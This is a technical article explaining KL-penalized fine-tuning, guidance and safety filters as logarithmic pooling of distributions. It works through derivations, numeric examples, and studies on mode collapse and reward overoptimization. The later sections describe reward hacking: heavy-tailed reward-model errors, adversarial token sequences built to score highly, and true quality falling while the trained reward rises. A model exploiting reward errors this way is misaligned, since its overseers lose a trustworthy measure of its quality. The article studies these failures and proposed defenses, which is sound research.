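# KL-regularized fine-tuning, guidance and safety filters as logarithmic pooling of distributions

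## What logarithmic pooling is and how a KL penalty produces it

Logarithmic pooling combines several probability distributions into one. For each possible outcome, it multiplies the probabilities that the distributions assign, each raised to a fixed power, then rescales the products to sum to one. Statisticians developed the method to combine the probability forecasts of several experts, and Genest and Zidek (1986) surveyed that literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Machine learning researchers reached the same formula while working on a different problem, how to combine several models of the same data. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, multiplied such models together with every power equal to one, and noted that the combined model is hard to sample from.

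The formula also describes what developers aim for when they adjust a generative AI model. A language model is a probability distribution over texts. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, then change its behavior, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces texts, a reward function scores them, and training raises the probability of texts that score well. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, π0, which is the model before this change. The exact solution to this penalized problem is a logarithmic pool that includes π0 as one of its distributions.

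### Two ways to combine distributions

Let p₁, …, pₖ be distributions over the same outcomes. These are the members of the pool, and each has a weight w. The linear pool, or mixture, is their weighted average:

linear(x) = w₁·p₁(x) + … + wₖ·pₖ(x)

The logarithmic pool multiplies where the linear pool adds:

pool(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₖ(x)^wₖ / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all outcomes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of log-probabilities, which explains the name. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) follows the standard convention that the weights in both pools are nonnegative and sum to one, but it also defines a version of the logarithmic pool with arbitrary real weights. That more general version is needed for AI models.

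Suppose two members assign probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) to three outcomes, and each member has weight one half. The linear pool is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). For the logarithmic pool, the products of square roots are 0.224, 0.224 and 0.4, and dividing them by their sum, 0.847, gives (0.264, 0.264, 0.472). The third outcome has a higher probability than in the linear pool because one member's low probability for each of the other outcomes lowers the product of square roots more than it lowers the average.

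Each pool also solves an optimization problem. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is the average, over samples from p, of log p minus log q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. Koliander and colleagues report that the linear pool is the q that minimizes the weighted sum of KL(pᵢ‖q) over the members pᵢ, while the logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted sum of KL(q‖pᵢ). *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* uses the same asymmetry to present each pool as the best choice under a scoring rule.

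The logarithmic case takes one line to prove. When the weights sum to one, writing out the logarithms gives

w₁·KL(q‖p₁) + … + wₖ·KL(q‖pₖ) = KL(q‖pool) − log Z

The last term does not depend on q, so the sum is smallest when q equals the pool, where it equals −log Z. In the example that is −log 0.847, or about 0.166. A similar rearrangement shows that if t is the true distribution, the pool's error KL(t‖pool) equals the weighted average of the members' errors KL(t‖pᵢ), plus log Z. Since log Z is never positive at these weights, the pool's error is never larger than that average. *Selecting Weighting Factors in Logarithmic Opinion Pools* (Heskes, 1997) shows that the familiar theory of averaging models under squared error also applies to any logarithmic pool when error is measured by KL divergence.

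### From a KL penalty to a pool

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why fine-tuning needs a penalty for drifting from the original model. Without one, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every text. Korbak and colleagues cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximization reduced the fluency and diversity of the output.

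The penalized objective is

J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − β·KL(π‖π0)

where r(x) is the reward for text x and the penalty strength β sets how much reward a given departure from π0 must earn. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, ν, for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero gives

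r(x) − β·(log(π(x)/π0(x)) + 1) − ν = 0

and solving for the logarithm gives

log π(x) = log π0(x) + r(x)/β − (ν + β)/β

The last term is the same for every text, so rescaling absorbs it. What remains is the tilted distribution:

πᵦ(x) = π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Zᵦ

The objective is strictly concave, so this maximum is unique. Fan assumes the rewards are bounded above, which keeps the normalizer Zᵦ finite.

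Suppose the base model gives three texts the probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the tilted distribution is about (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). Halving β to 0.5 gives (0.07, 0.27, 0.66), and raising it to 2 gives (0.44, 0.36, 0.20), which is closer to the base model. Texts with equal rewards would keep the ratio they had under π0 for any β.

Substituting πᵦ back into the objective produces a useful identity:

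J(π) = β·log Zᵦ − β·KL(π‖πᵦ)

Maximizing penalized reward is therefore equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the model to the tilted distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and πᵦ as the posterior. Training is then variational inference, which searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions the network can represent, which may not include πᵦ.

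Their reading separates the choice of target distribution from the choice of how to reach it, which people tend to conflate when they talk of "maximizing reward". A tuned model can misbehave because its target was wrong or because training stopped short of the target, and these problems need different fixes. Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Their evidence is that reward maximization without a divergence term degrades models, while methods that minimize a different divergence, and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Their case is reasonable, but the pooling view needs only the identity above, which holds whatever the procedure is called. They concede that the Bayesian account doesn't explain some regularities, such as the finding that expected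 reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π0) during training. Fan points out that many practical algorithms optimize substitutes for J, so they may not reach the tilted distribution.

To see the pool, define a second distribution ρ(x) proportional to exp(r(x)). It assigns high probability to high-reward texts and takes no account of whether the base model would ever write them. Then

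πᵦ(x) ∝ π0(x)^1 · ρ(x)^(1/β)

This is a logarithmic pool of π0, with weight 1, and ρ, with weight 1/β. Changing β changes only the weight on the reward. If there are infinitely many texts, the sum of exp(r) may be infinite, but its product with π0 still has a finite sum. In that case, ρ is an unnormalized factor.

### Weights that sum to more than one

The two weights add up to 1 + 1/β, which is always more than one. Dividing each weight by this sum gives an ordinary pool in the same proportions, with weights β/(1+β) on π0 and 1/(1+β) on ρ. The tilted distribution is that ordinary pool raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. At β = 0.1, the ordinary pool has weights of about 0.09 and 0.91, and the power is 11. Raising a distribution to a power above one increases the ratio of any larger probability to any smaller one, so the tilted distribution is sharper than the ordinary pool.

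The result is sharper than the ordinary pool because rewarding a high average score also penalizes entropy. Up to a constant, the average of r(x) under π equals −KL(π‖ρ) − H(π), where the entropy H(π) measures how spread out π is. Without the entropy term, the objective would have only the two KL terms and would produce the ordinary pool.

For example, let the reward be log π0(x), so that ρ is identical to π0, and set β = 1. Both members are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). An ordinary pool of two identical members returns them unchanged, but here the result is proportional to (0.36, 0.09, 0.01), or about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The added concentration is relative to the ordinary pool, and tuning does not always make a model more concentrated than its base. In the earlier example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the tilted distribution at β = 1 was flatter than π0 because the reward was higher for texts that were less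 likely under π0.

Whether weights like these are a defect depends on what the members are. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (Razo and Cohen, 2026) works through the case of two members with equal weights. If the members are two opinions about the same question, a repeated opinion should add nothing, which forces weights of one half. If they are separate factors that each contribute something, a factor constant across outcomes should leave the other unchanged, which forces weights of one. KL-penalized training fits the second description. A constant reward should return the base model exactly, and it does so only because π0 has weight 1. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019), weights that sum to one treat the sources as fully redundant and so tend to give cautious predictions, while a weight of one for each source treats them as independent and can give overconfident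 predictions. In fine-tuning, the reward model and the base model may well have learned from overlapping text, in which case a small β counts the overlap many times.

### A zero from any member is a veto

If a member with positive weight gives an outcome zero probability, the product for that outcome is zero, whatever the other members assign. For example, pooling (0.7, 0.3, 0) with (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) at equal weights gives about (0.56, 0.44, 0), while the linear pool would give the third outcome 0.25. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, combined eight experts' opinions on steel flows through the US economy and observed that a linear pool is more conservative in that it keeps every value that any expert finds plausible. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Variational Autoencoder*, trace the difference to the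 direction of the KL divergence. KL(q‖pᵢ) is infinite if q puts any probability where pᵢ has none, so the minimizer must give those outcomes zero probability. With the arguments reversed, the divergence is infinite if q leaves out an outcome that pᵢ includes, so the minimizer must keep every outcome that some member includes.

For a tuned model, this means that no finite reward can produce a text outside the support of π0, the set of texts to which π0 gives positive probability. Exact zeros are uncommon in language models, because the output layer ordinarily gives every token some positive probability, so in practice π0 strongly penalizes rare texts instead of vetoing them. If the zero above is replaced with one in a million, the third outcome gets about 0.1 percent at weights of one half and about two in a million at weights of one each. In the tilted distribution, a text with a base probability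 of one in a million needs a reward advantage of ln(500,000)·β, or about 13.1β, to become as likely as a text with a base probability of one half. This advantage is proportional to β, so rare behaviors are easy to reach when β is small and effectively out of reach when it is large.

A negative weight reverses the veto, because dividing by a small probability gives a large result. Classifier-free guidance, which makes image generators follow their prompts more closely, gives the unconditional model a weight of 1−γ, which is negative when the guidance scale γ exceeds one.

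### Shared evidence and shared restrictions

Suppose everyone on a panel of experts learns the same new fact. They can each update by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by how likely the fact would be under that outcome, and then pool their distributions. Or they can pool first and then update the result. Madansky (1964) called a pooling rule externally Bayesian if both orders give the same answer. Genest (1984) showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool with weights summing to one is the only such rule. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) characterized every rule with the property in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*.

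Updating each member before pooling gives the same result as updating the pool, whatever the evidence, only if the weights sum to one. If the evidence multiplies each member by L(x), the pooled product contains L(x) raised to the sum of the weights, whereas updating after pooling multiplies by L(x) once. For example, suppose both members are (0.5, 0.5) and the evidence favors the first outcome two to one. Pooling and then updating gives odds of 2 to 1 at any weights. Updating and then pooling also gives 2 to 1 if each weight is one half, but 4 to 1 if each weight is one, because the evidence is counted twice. In a tilted distribution with β = 0.1, the weights sum to 11, so evidence of 2 to 1 applied to both π0 and ρ would become 2,048 to 1. Evidence applied only to π0 keeps its strength because π0 has weight 1, while evidence applied only to ρ is raised to the power 1/β.

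A hard restriction to a set of allowed outcomes, by contrast, gives the same result whether we remove the forbidden outcomes from each member before pooling or from the pool afterwards. This holds for any positive weights, as long as some allowed outcome has positive probability in the pool. The restriction multiplies each probability by an indicator, equal to 1 inside the set and 0 outside, and raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing. For example, suppose we pool (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) again, with weights of one each, and forbid the second outcome. In either order the first outcome ends at 0.238 and the third at 0.762. The order does matter for the linear pool. At equal weights, the first outcome gets 0.429 if pooling comes first and 0.378 if the restriction comes first.

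Roche calls this property invariance by hypothesis elimination and notes that external Bayesianity is stronger. Papers do not always distinguish the two. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, define external Bayesianity by conditioning on an event, which is a hard restriction. Under that definition, a logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian for any positive weights, and the weights must sum to one only because of a separate requirement that the pool preserve a unanimous opinion. The difference matters in practice for AI models because a safety filter that blocks some outputs outright is a hard restriction, whereas a graded reward acts like evidence.

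### Adding up outcomes

People usually want to know how often a model refuses a request or gives correct advice, rather than the probability of one exact text. Each of these rates is a sum of probabilities over many texts, and logarithmic pooling does not preserve such sums.

Suppose the first two outcomes in the earlier example, (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), are two wordings of a refusal, and the third is a helpful answer. Both members then refuse with probability 0.6. If we merge the two wordings before pooling, each member becomes (0.6, 0.4), so the equal-weight pool also refuses with probability 0.6. If we pool the three outcomes first and then add the probabilities of the two wordings, the pool refuses with probability 0.264 + 0.264 = 0.528, which is lower than the 0.6 that both members assign.

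Refusal loses probability because the members divide it differently between the two wordings. Before rescaling, the two refusals contribute 0.224 each, or 0.447 in total, whereas identical members would have contributed 0.6. The helpful answer keeps its full 0.4. By Hölder's inequality, when the weights sum to one, the unscaled total of a group of outcomes can never exceed the weighted geometric mean of the members' totals for that group, and it falls short whenever the members divide the group differently. Rescaling then shifts the lost share to groups on which the members differ less. A behavior that can take many forms can therefore lose probability to one with a single fixed form, even when every member assigns the two equal probability.

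The linear pool avoids this problem because the order of two additions doesn't matter. Koliander and colleagues prove that the linear pool is the only rule that both preserves unanimous opinions and lets one compute the pooled probability of any event from the members' probabilities of that event. Pennock and Wellman cite a proof by Genest that a rule can preserve unanimous opinions, commute with shared updates and commute with adding up outcomes only if it copies one member, so no other rule combines the strengths of both pools.

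Sharpening raises a distribution to a positive power. This never changes the ranking of individual outcomes, but the overall size of the weights can change which of two behaviors is more common. Razo and Cohen give an example with four outcomes whose products are 0.9, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3. With weights of one, the first two outcomes total 0.91 and the last two total 0.60. With weights of one half, the first two total 1.049 and the last two total 1.095.

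Logarithmic pooling does not commute with addition, so stepwise pooling, which pools the distributions for each next token or each step of image generation, generally gives a different distribution from pooling whole outputs. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a next token is the total probability of all the texts that could follow from it. Stepwise pooling combines these totals instead of the probabilities of the finished texts.

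## Fine-tuning a language model on a graded reward

A graded reward scores each output on a continuous scale instead of only passing or failing it. In language-model training, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers usually limit the damage from errors in these scores with the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes this penalty as the most popular choice as of 2026. The exact optimum of training with this penalty is the tilted distribution πᵦ.

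### The odds rule

Dividing the tilted probability of one output, x, by that of another, y, cancels the normalizer and leaves

πᵦ(x)/πᵦ(y) = (π0(x)/π0(y)) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

After tuning, the odds between two outputs equal their base odds times a factor that depends only on β and the difference in their rewards, so no other output affects these odds.

Suppose a model has four possible replies to a prompt, with base probabilities 0.50, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.01. The first two are good answers in different styles, and each earns a reward of 1. The third is evasive and earns 0, and the fourth is harmful and earns −2. With β = 0.5, the multipliers exp(r/β) are 7.39, 7.39, 1 and 0.018. Multiplying each base probability by its multiplier and dividing by the sum of the products, 5.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.676, 0.271, 0.053 and 0.00003.

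The two good replies keep their base odds of 2.5 to 1 at every β, because their rewards are equal. As β approaches zero, their probabilities approach 0.714 and 0.286, which are the base model's probabilities renormalized over these two replies. The odds between two groups of outputs also stay the same if every output in both groups earns the same reward.

The harmful reply becomes about 300 times rarer but still appears about 33.5 times in a million. A developer who sampled a thousand replies would have a 97 percent chance of not seeing it. Halving β to 0.25 cuts the rate to about one in 11 million, but no finite reward brings it to zero. The base model's veto keeps replies outside its support at zero.

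An output gains probability only if its reward exceeds β·log Zᵦ, which is about 0.85 in the example. This break-even level is close to the base model's average reward, here 0.68, when β is very large, and it rises toward the highest available reward as β shrinks. An output can therefore score above the base model's average and become less likely after tuning.

The rule compares single outputs. For a behavior that many outputs share, the multiplier is the base model's average of exp(r/β) over those outputs, and the highest-scoring outputs dominate that average. Suppose behaviors A and B each have a base probability of 0.5. Every text showing A has a reward of 1, while texts showing B have a reward of 0 or 2 equally often, so the average reward is 1 for both. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.4 for A and 27.8 for B, and B's probability rises to 0.79. The increase is the same even if B's high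 scores are errors in the reward model.

### Why the target itself can be narrow

Researchers have often observed that reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, the model produces only one or a few of the many good outputs. A common explanation is the direction of the KL divergence, since minimizing KL(π‖p) tends to make a restricted model π settle on one peak of p. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the tilted distribution is often narrow itself, so even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would produce a narrow model.

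They derive two causes from the odds rule. The first is that a linear difference in reward becomes an exponential difference in probability. With β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Unless two good answers score almost identically, the tuned model will in practice produce only one of them. The second is that tuning preserves the base model's odds between answers with equal rewards, which correct answers often have in mathematics training. If the base model writes one correct solution a thousand times as often as another, the tuned model should do the same.

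If one output has a higher reward but a lower base probability than another, the two become equally likely at exactly one β, which is the difference in reward divided by the difference in log base probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on a toy distribution over 100 tokens. One group of tokens had reward 0.75 and log base probability −4.05, and another had reward 1.0 and log base probability −5.95. The formula gives a crossover at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In their training runs, the preferred group switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

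*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the seemingly opposite conclusion that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that the optimum gives every action positive probability if the base model does. The proof is correct, but positive probability is a very weak guarantee. In the four-reply example with β = 0.001, the harmful reply has a probability of less than 10⁻¹³⁰⁰, which is indistinguishable from zero by sampling.

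GX-Chen and colleagues' title is nonetheless stronger than their second result justifies. With equal rewards, the target preserves the base model's relative variety among correct answers without adding to it, so any lack of variety among them comes from the base model. The conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), keeps the title but states in its abstract that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated targets, which is easier to defend.

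Swapping the arguments of the penalty, so that training subtracts β·KL(π0‖π), does not fix the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then becomes β·π0(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards still keep their base odds, but probability falls much more slowly as reward decreases. At β = 0.5 the four replies get about 0.639, 0.256, 0.104 and 0.0015, so the harmful one is more than 40 times as common as under the usual penalty. The swap also removes the base model's veto. If the best rewards lie outside the support of π0, the optimum can put probability there, because KL(π0‖π) averages only over outputs that π0 produces. This has some practical relevance because GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, may have penalized the swapped divergence by accident.

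### Raising the reward of unlikely good outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good outputs end up equally likely. The developer picks a threshold τ for a good score and an anchor z, the good output with the highest base probability. Outputs below the threshold keep their reward. Every output y at or above it gets

r(z) + β·(log π0(z) − log π0(y))

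The second term adds reward to outputs that are unlikely under the base model, and it exactly cancels π0(y) in the tilted distribution. In the four-reply example with τ = 1, the first reply is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the second reply's reward rises to 1.458. The target probabilities become about 0.481, 0.481 and 0.038, with the harmful reply at 24 in a million. In practice the algorithm picks its anchor from each batch of sampled outputs, so it needs only a few extra lines of code.

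In pooling terms, MARA lowers the base model's weight from 1 to 0 among outputs above the threshold and leaves it at 1 elsewhere. Above the threshold, this removes the base model's protection against strange text that happens to score well, a drawback that does not appear in the four-reply example. If a reward model scores some kinds of gibberish above the threshold, the MARA target makes each such text as likely as the best ordinary answer, and there may be vastly more gibberish than good answers. Training may never reach these texts, because the model learns only from its own samples, but then the model avoids them only because training is incomplete.

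GX-Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write a random integer that is either 1 or 2. A correctly formatted 1 or 2 earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They ran ordinary KL-penalized training with several values of β and random seeds. All but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still produced the two numbers almost equally often.

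The odds rule cannot fully explain that collapse. Both answers earn the same reward, so the exact target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. That target puts nearly all its probability on 1 only if the base model almost never wrote 2, and even then it can't explain the minority of runs that ended on 2. Training must have narrowed the model beyond its target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such narrowing to maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that when a network cannot represent the target, a small β makes gains in average reward outweigh closeness to the base model, so training drifts toward narrow but high-scoring models.

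The second experiment used open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot logs, using scores from a reward model. They ran MARA with the usual penalty and with the swapped one, and compared it with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. They then generated ten replies to each prompt from a separate test set and scored them with a different, larger reward model.

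| Method | Training reward | Test reward | Distinct kinds of reply | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, swapped penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the test reward and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds of reply. On these figures, ordinary training hardly reduced the number of distinct kinds of reply, and MARA's gain with the usual penalty is too small to distinguish from noise. Its gain with the swapped penalty is more convincing. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the replies' meanings lie, fell under every method. MARA improved the test reward with little loss of training reward, but this is modest evidence because it comes from one small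 model and one training set.

The third experiment used models that write molecules as strings of characters to search for candidate drugs. The reward multiplied a simulated binding score by measures of drug-likeness, hydrogen bonding and ease of synthesis. GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm that also keeps the model close to a pretrained one, and allowed each run 10,000 reward evaluations. On one task, REINVENT alone found an average of 6,569 distinct molecules scoring at least 0.80 and 1,614 scoring at least 0.85, while REINVENT with MARA found 6,834 and 1,796. On a harder task, which permitted only one kind of chemical reaction, REINVENT alone averaged 5,433 and 1,098 at the same thresholds, and REINVENT with MARA averaged 5,635 and 1,235.

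These comparisons use one setting of σ, REINVENT's weight on the reward, which plays the role of 1/β. The full results cover three settings of σ, two tasks and two thresholds, which gives twelve comparisons. MARA has the higher average yield in nine of them. REINVENT has the higher yield in the other three, which are among the four at the middle setting. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between the five random seeds. MARA also did not increase broader structural diversity. On the first task at the 0.80 threshold, one measure of it fell from 67 to 59. The chemistry results are stronger evidence for a small gain in search efficiency than for a solution to collapse.

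### When reward errors have heavy tails

The tilted distribution exists only if the normalizer Zᵦ, the base model's average of exp(r/β), is finite. Whether it is finite depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare under the base model.

If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, Zᵦ is finite for every β. Tuning raises the average reward by s²/β at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s times the square root of twice the divergence. This matches the square-root growth that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. If the chance of a reward above x falls off as exp(−x/b), Zᵦ is finite only for β greater than b. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that this chance falls off more slowly than every exponential, Zᵦ is infinite for all β.

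Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) raised the concern in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that errors in a reward model could behave this way. They write the reward as true utility plus an error and prove that, when the base model's rewards have a heavy tail, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. To construct such a policy, they pick a high reward threshold and raise the total probability of outputs above it, keeping relative probabilities unchanged among the outputs on each side of the threshold.

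For example, suppose a share 1/x³ of the base model's outputs scores above x, for any x of at least 1. The average reward is then 1.5, and one output in a trillion scores above 10,000. Raising that share to one in a thousand lifts the average reward to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02. Raising the share above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same average reward with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the tail is instead exponential, with the share above x falling as e^(−x/b), a gain of 15 requires a divergence of about 15/b however high the threshold, because the divergence depends on the logarithm of an output's rarity, which grows in proportion to the reward.

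If true utility has a light tail, the extreme scores come from errors, and a model very close to the base model in KL divergence must have nearly the same average utility. Its reward can still be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The penalized objective then has no maximum, and the pool has no normalized form. Training might still avoid such models, since many other kinds of model also score well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow large.

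They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then average utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. Their definition of light-tailed includes exponential tails, but with an exponential tail no optimum exists once β falls below b, so this limit requires a tail thinner than any exponential.

A language model with a limited context can write only finitely many texts, so finite rewards always give a finite Zᵦ, and the pool exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. With such a reward, a few texts with extreme reward errors can hold nearly all of the pool's probability.

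To test whether real reward models behave like this, they used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were more ambiguous, but a smaller reward model gave roughly normal scores on random tokens too. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored about 2.6 points above the chat model's average and had a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it one percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

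This tradeoff is unfavorable for a policy, but how unfavorable depends on β. By the odds rule, an advantage of 2.6 points outweighs a log-probability of −1,340 once β falls below about 0.002. The exact target would then favor the adversarial sequence over any text of average score, though not necessarily over ordinary texts with high scores. Light tails ensure that the pool exists, but a very small β can still give reward errors too much weight.

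### Dependent errors and stronger penalties

Light tails also do not explain an earlier finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who reported in 2023 that true performance eventually falls as training pushes a learned reward higher. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on utility, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. In their example, normally distributed noise affects only outputs of middling utility, so selecting for very high scores selects for noise, and average utility returns to the base level.

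Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) report in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* that when utility and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect. The example above shows that this can't hold for every kind of dependence. They do find overoptimization when errors have heavy tails. This agrees with *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which shows that a power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal's can make the score and the goal negatively correlated among the highest scores.

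Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, provide some of the best data on real reward models, although they study best-of-N selection instead of KL-penalized training. Best-of-N draws N replies from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. For bounded utility and independent errors, they prove that as N grows, average utility approaches its maximum if the errors are normal and returns to the base average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors have a Laplace distribution, whose tails are exponential, average utility levels off in between, at the average utility of a tilted distribution whose reward is the true utility and whose β is the scale of the errors. If errors vary most among bad replies, best-of-N can do worse than random selection even when the errors are normal.

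Gui and colleagues then examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, using prompts with known correct answers and 32 replies to each. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of replies by score was less accurate than the average reply. With one of those reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. With three others, the top-scoring reply was less accurate than a randomly chosen one, by up to 17 points. A set of 32 replies is too small to detect errors that affect one reply in a million, and a model tuned with a small β may concentrate on such replies.

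The clearest evidence for KL-penalized training comes from rewards that researchers deliberately made heavy-tailed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, note that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. This preserves the ranking of replies, so best-of-N would choose the same ones, but it greatly changes the tilted distribution, which depends on the sizes of the scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards and used a stronger reward model's score as a stand-in for true quality. Under a KL penalty, that score rose at first and then collapsed while the training reward generally kept rising.

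Replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence prevented the collapse. This divergence raises the ratio π/π0 to a power before averaging, so it penalizes large increases in an output's probability more severely. With a limit on the Rényi divergence of order α, the optimum is proportional to π0(x)·(r(x) − t)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above a threshold t, and zero below t. The optimum is still the base model times a function of the reward, but that function now grows as a power of the reward instead of exponentially. With α = 2 and a limit that puts t at −1, the four replies have probabilities 0.592, 0.237, 0.172 and 0. The harmful reply has probability zero, which no finite reward can achieve under a KL penalty, while the evasive reply is more than three times as likely as in the original example.

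Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless token sequences. This time the heavy tail arose without transforming the scores. An outside reward model's rating rose and then fell under KL, but leveled off with orders 2 and 4. Both experiments measured quality with another reward model rather than human judgment. The theorem is also narrower than the experiments may suggest, since it limits how far the flawed reward can be inflated but does not guarantee any gain in true utility.

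Other researchers have proposed related changes. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty to offset statistical error in the reward model. This penalty is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the reward distribution's tail for each prompt and uses that to set how cautiously to select among sampled replies.

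A simpler approach is to bound the reward, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends. Any bounded reward makes Zᵦ finite. If the reward ranges from 0 to 1, tuning can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most exp(1/β). This is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but e¹⁰⁰⁰ at β = 0.001, so the bound protects little when β is very small. Bounding can also introduce an error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose real profits and losses are heavy-tailed. Clipping its rewards would leave it with no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

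## Fine-tuning on a pass-or-fail test

For some tasks, a computer can check an answer by comparing a final number with the known solution, running a program against unit tests, or verifying a formal proof. Developers can then give a reward of 1 to outputs that pass and 0 to those that fail, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It has become a standard way to train models to reason. It also tends to make their answers less varied, and some tuned models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts at each problem.

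### The filtered model

With only two reward values, the tilted distribution multiplies the probability of every passing output by exp(1/β), leaves failing outputs alone, and rescales. As β falls to zero, the failing outputs lose all their probability. The limit is the filtered model, the base model conditioned on passing:

π\*(x) = π0(x)/A if x passes, and 0 if x fails

Here A is the base pass rate. All passing outputs receive the same reward, so by the odds rule their odds relative to one another stay the same as in the base model at every β, and therefore in the limit. A small β has no score differences among them to magnify, so the filtered model is narrow only if the base model already gave a few passing outputs much higher probability than the rest.

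Many other distributions also pass every time, including one that repeats a single correct answer forever, and the average reward cannot distinguish between them. The KL penalty can. Wherever a fully passing distribution q puts probability, π0(x) equals A·π\*(x), and therefore

KL(q‖π0) = KL(q‖π\*) − log A

The last term is the same for every q, and the first term is zero only when q is the filtered model. So of all the distributions whose outputs always pass, the filtered model is the closest to the base model, and its divergence from the base model is −log A.

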